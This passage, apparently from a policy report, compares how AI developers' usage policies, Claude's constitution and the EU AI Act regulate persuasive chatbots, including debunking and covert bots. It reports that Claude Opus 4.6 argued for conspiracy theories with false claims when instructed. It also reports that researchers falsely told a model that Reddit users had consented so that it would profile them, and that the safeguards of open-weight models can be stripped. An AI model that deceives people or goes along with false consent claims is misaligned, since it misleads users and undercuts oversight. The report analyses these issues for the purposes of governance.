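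Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive AI in the version of its safety framework published later that year, but thought the capability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. It has since focused on whether Claude treats political views fairly. In November 2025, it published a test that gives a model matching requests from the left and the right, such as a request to defend each party's health policy, and compares the quality of the answers. The test can reveal political slant, but a model that persuaded people equally well in both directions would pass.

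### Rules for people who use the models

Unlike tests before release, usage policies apply to the people who build things with a model. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, it said it would rely on restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. Its October 2025 usage policies also ban deception, spam, impersonation and exploiting people's vulnerabilities.

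Under the Model Spec, the model should be objective by default and never pursue its own agenda, including by leaving out relevant facts. It may write a persuasive political article for a general audience, but it should not tailor one to exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The two documents therefore set different limits. The model can help a student write a speech in favour of a new tax, but a campaign group can't use it to lobby for the same tax.

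Anthropic had a similar ban on campaigning until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to deception, election disruption and voter targeting. It also requires public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, has the most detailed rules on influence. Claude may change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. The constitution also forbids paltering, which is creating a false impression with true statements, as a form of deception.

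The constitution also tells Claude to protect people's ability to reach their own conclusions, partly because Claude talks to so many people that even slight nudges could make their opinions more alike. On contested political questions, Claude should give balanced information and usually keep its opinions to itself. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so plainly, even if people don't want to hear it. This is close to the position of those who want AI to inform people without arguing for a side. Claude can still write a one-sided essay when someone asks for one, because both it and the user know the essay isn't a statement of Claude's own view.

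Models don't always follow written rules. Claude Opus 4.6 came out after the constitution, but when Costello and colleagues told it to argue for conspiracy theories, it nearly always did, often using false claims. The exception for one-sided essays shouldn't apply, because the participants hadn't asked for a one-sided case and didn't know the AI had been told to make one.

Google and xAI regulate persuasion in less detail. Google's December 2024 policy forbids trying to deceive people by misleading them about elections or harmful health practices, or by passing off AI-written content as human. It allows exceptions for education, science and uses whose public benefits substantially outweigh their harms. xAI's January 2025 policy mostly asks users to obey the law, avoid harming others and respect the model's safeguards. The same debunking bot could therefore be subject to quite different rules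 depending on which company's model it used.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers techniques that people can't consciously perceive and techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. It applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

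The ban requires significant harm, so much manipulation remains legal under it. For example, an AI could use an invented study of aircraft exhaust to talk someone out of the chemtrail theory. This is deceptive, but it probably doesn't cause the person significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measured manipulative tactics whether or not they caused harm. They also point out that harms too small to count as significant for one person could add up across a society.

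Since August 2026, the Act has also required that people who talk with an AI system be told that it is one, unless this is obvious. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These rules apply to both true and false messages and don't require proof of harm.

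The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried because a draft had made testing for threats to democracy optional. The final version, published that July, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every company signing the safety chapter must assess. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter, and Meta refused. The code is probably the main reason manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's documents, since the California law that OpenAI's new framework also covers does not list manipulation.

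### Four cases

The table shows how these rules apply to four persuaders that promote true beliefs, assuming each runs on a commercial model and has European users.

| Persuader | Developers' rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in debunking bot | Generally allowed, but OpenAI forbids campaigning and lobbying | Allowed if users know it is an AI |
| Health agency's vaccine chatbot | Allowed for general information; personal medical advice may need a professional | Allowed if users know it is an AI |
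| Labelled bot that replies unasked | May count as spam | Allowed, since the label discloses the AI |
| Covert bot | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid the deception | Breaks the disclosure rule; the manipulation ban applies only if significant harm is likely |

The opt-in bot has few problems as long as it sticks to subjects such as contrails. Correcting a candidate's false claims during an election is less clearly acceptable, because a fact-check that mostly hurts one side can look like campaigning. Similarly, the health agency's chatbot can explain how well a vaccine works, but urging people to support a mandate is political advocacy and may count as lobbying.

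For the labelled bot, the website's rules matter more than the developer's rules or EU law, because an operator could follow both of those and still break the website's rules. X invites AI systems to write Community Notes, YouTube removed many of Logé and Ghori's comments, and r/changemyview bans AI comments altogether.

The covert bot breaks the most rules, but it is also the hardest to catch. Since 2019, California has banned bots that mislead people about being artificial, but only if they do so to sell something or influence a vote. The law would not cover a secret bot that argued about contrails. Developers' rules also depend partly on what operators tell the model. The Zurich researchers got their model to profile Reddit users by falsely telling it that the users had consented.

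### Benign uses and research that the rules can stop

OpenAI's ban on campaigning applies whether or not a campaign is honest. That makes it easy to enforce, but the ban also prohibits some honest campaigns. For example, a charity would break the rule by using accurate evidence to lobby for clean water. Anthropic's narrower rule allows more of this work, but the company's staff have to judge which campaigns are deceptive.

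Rules on medical advice can limit a vaccine chatbot when people most need its help. OpenAI doesn't allow its models to give tailored medical advice that requires a licence unless a suitable professional is involved. If a parent asks whether a vaccine is safe for a child with a particular allergy, the chatbot can give general facts and suggest calling a doctor. This is sensible because a wrong answer could be dangerous. But the debunking trials suggest that people respond best when an AI addresses their own reasons, and in health those reasons are often personal. An agency could keep nurses available to take over such conversations, though this would cost far more than the chatbot.

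Safeguards also hinder research into misuse. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it argued against them in most conversations. This is good behaviour for a public chatbot, but it doesn't show how persuasive the model would be if someone got past its safeguards. Developers can find out by testing a version that rarely refuses, as OpenAI does for the capabilities it still tracks. Outside researchers usually don't have such a version, so for persuasion they may learn mainly whether a model will mislead people, not how well it could.

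Research ethics limit what even developers can test. Akbulut and colleagues used fictitious products and small bonuses because deliberately causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible. Their results are therefore weak evidence of whether a model has reached a threshold defined by severe harm, so DeepMind has to rely partly on expert judgment.

### Where the rules leave gaps

Usage policies and monitoring work only while a model runs on the developer's own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, as Google DeepMind acknowledges in its discussion of stolen or released models. The student project found that such models also tend to comply when asked to promote conspiracy claims. An honest charity that uses a commercial model therefore has to follow restrictions that a dishonest group can avoid by downloading an open-weight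 model.

The European code leaves this gap open because it covers only the most powerful models, which the AI Act identifies mainly by a threshold for the computing used to train them. The small Llama model falls far below that threshold, even though reply selection made it about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

No developer or law discussed here requires an operator to show that a persuader's claims are true before launching it, or to keep checking them afterwards. Anthropic and Google forbid some kinds of misinformation, but an operator who sincerely promotes a mistaken belief isn't trying to deceive anyone. A health agency that built a chatbot on official advice in March 2020 could have followed every rule in the table while persuading people that COVID-19 was not airborne.

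Laws about conduct cover more cases than rules about models. The EU's ban on manipulation and its disclosure duties apply to an AI persuader whichever model it runs on, including one its operator downloaded. But no one can enforce these laws until someone discovers that an account is a bot, and Reddit missed some of the Zurich team's accounts.
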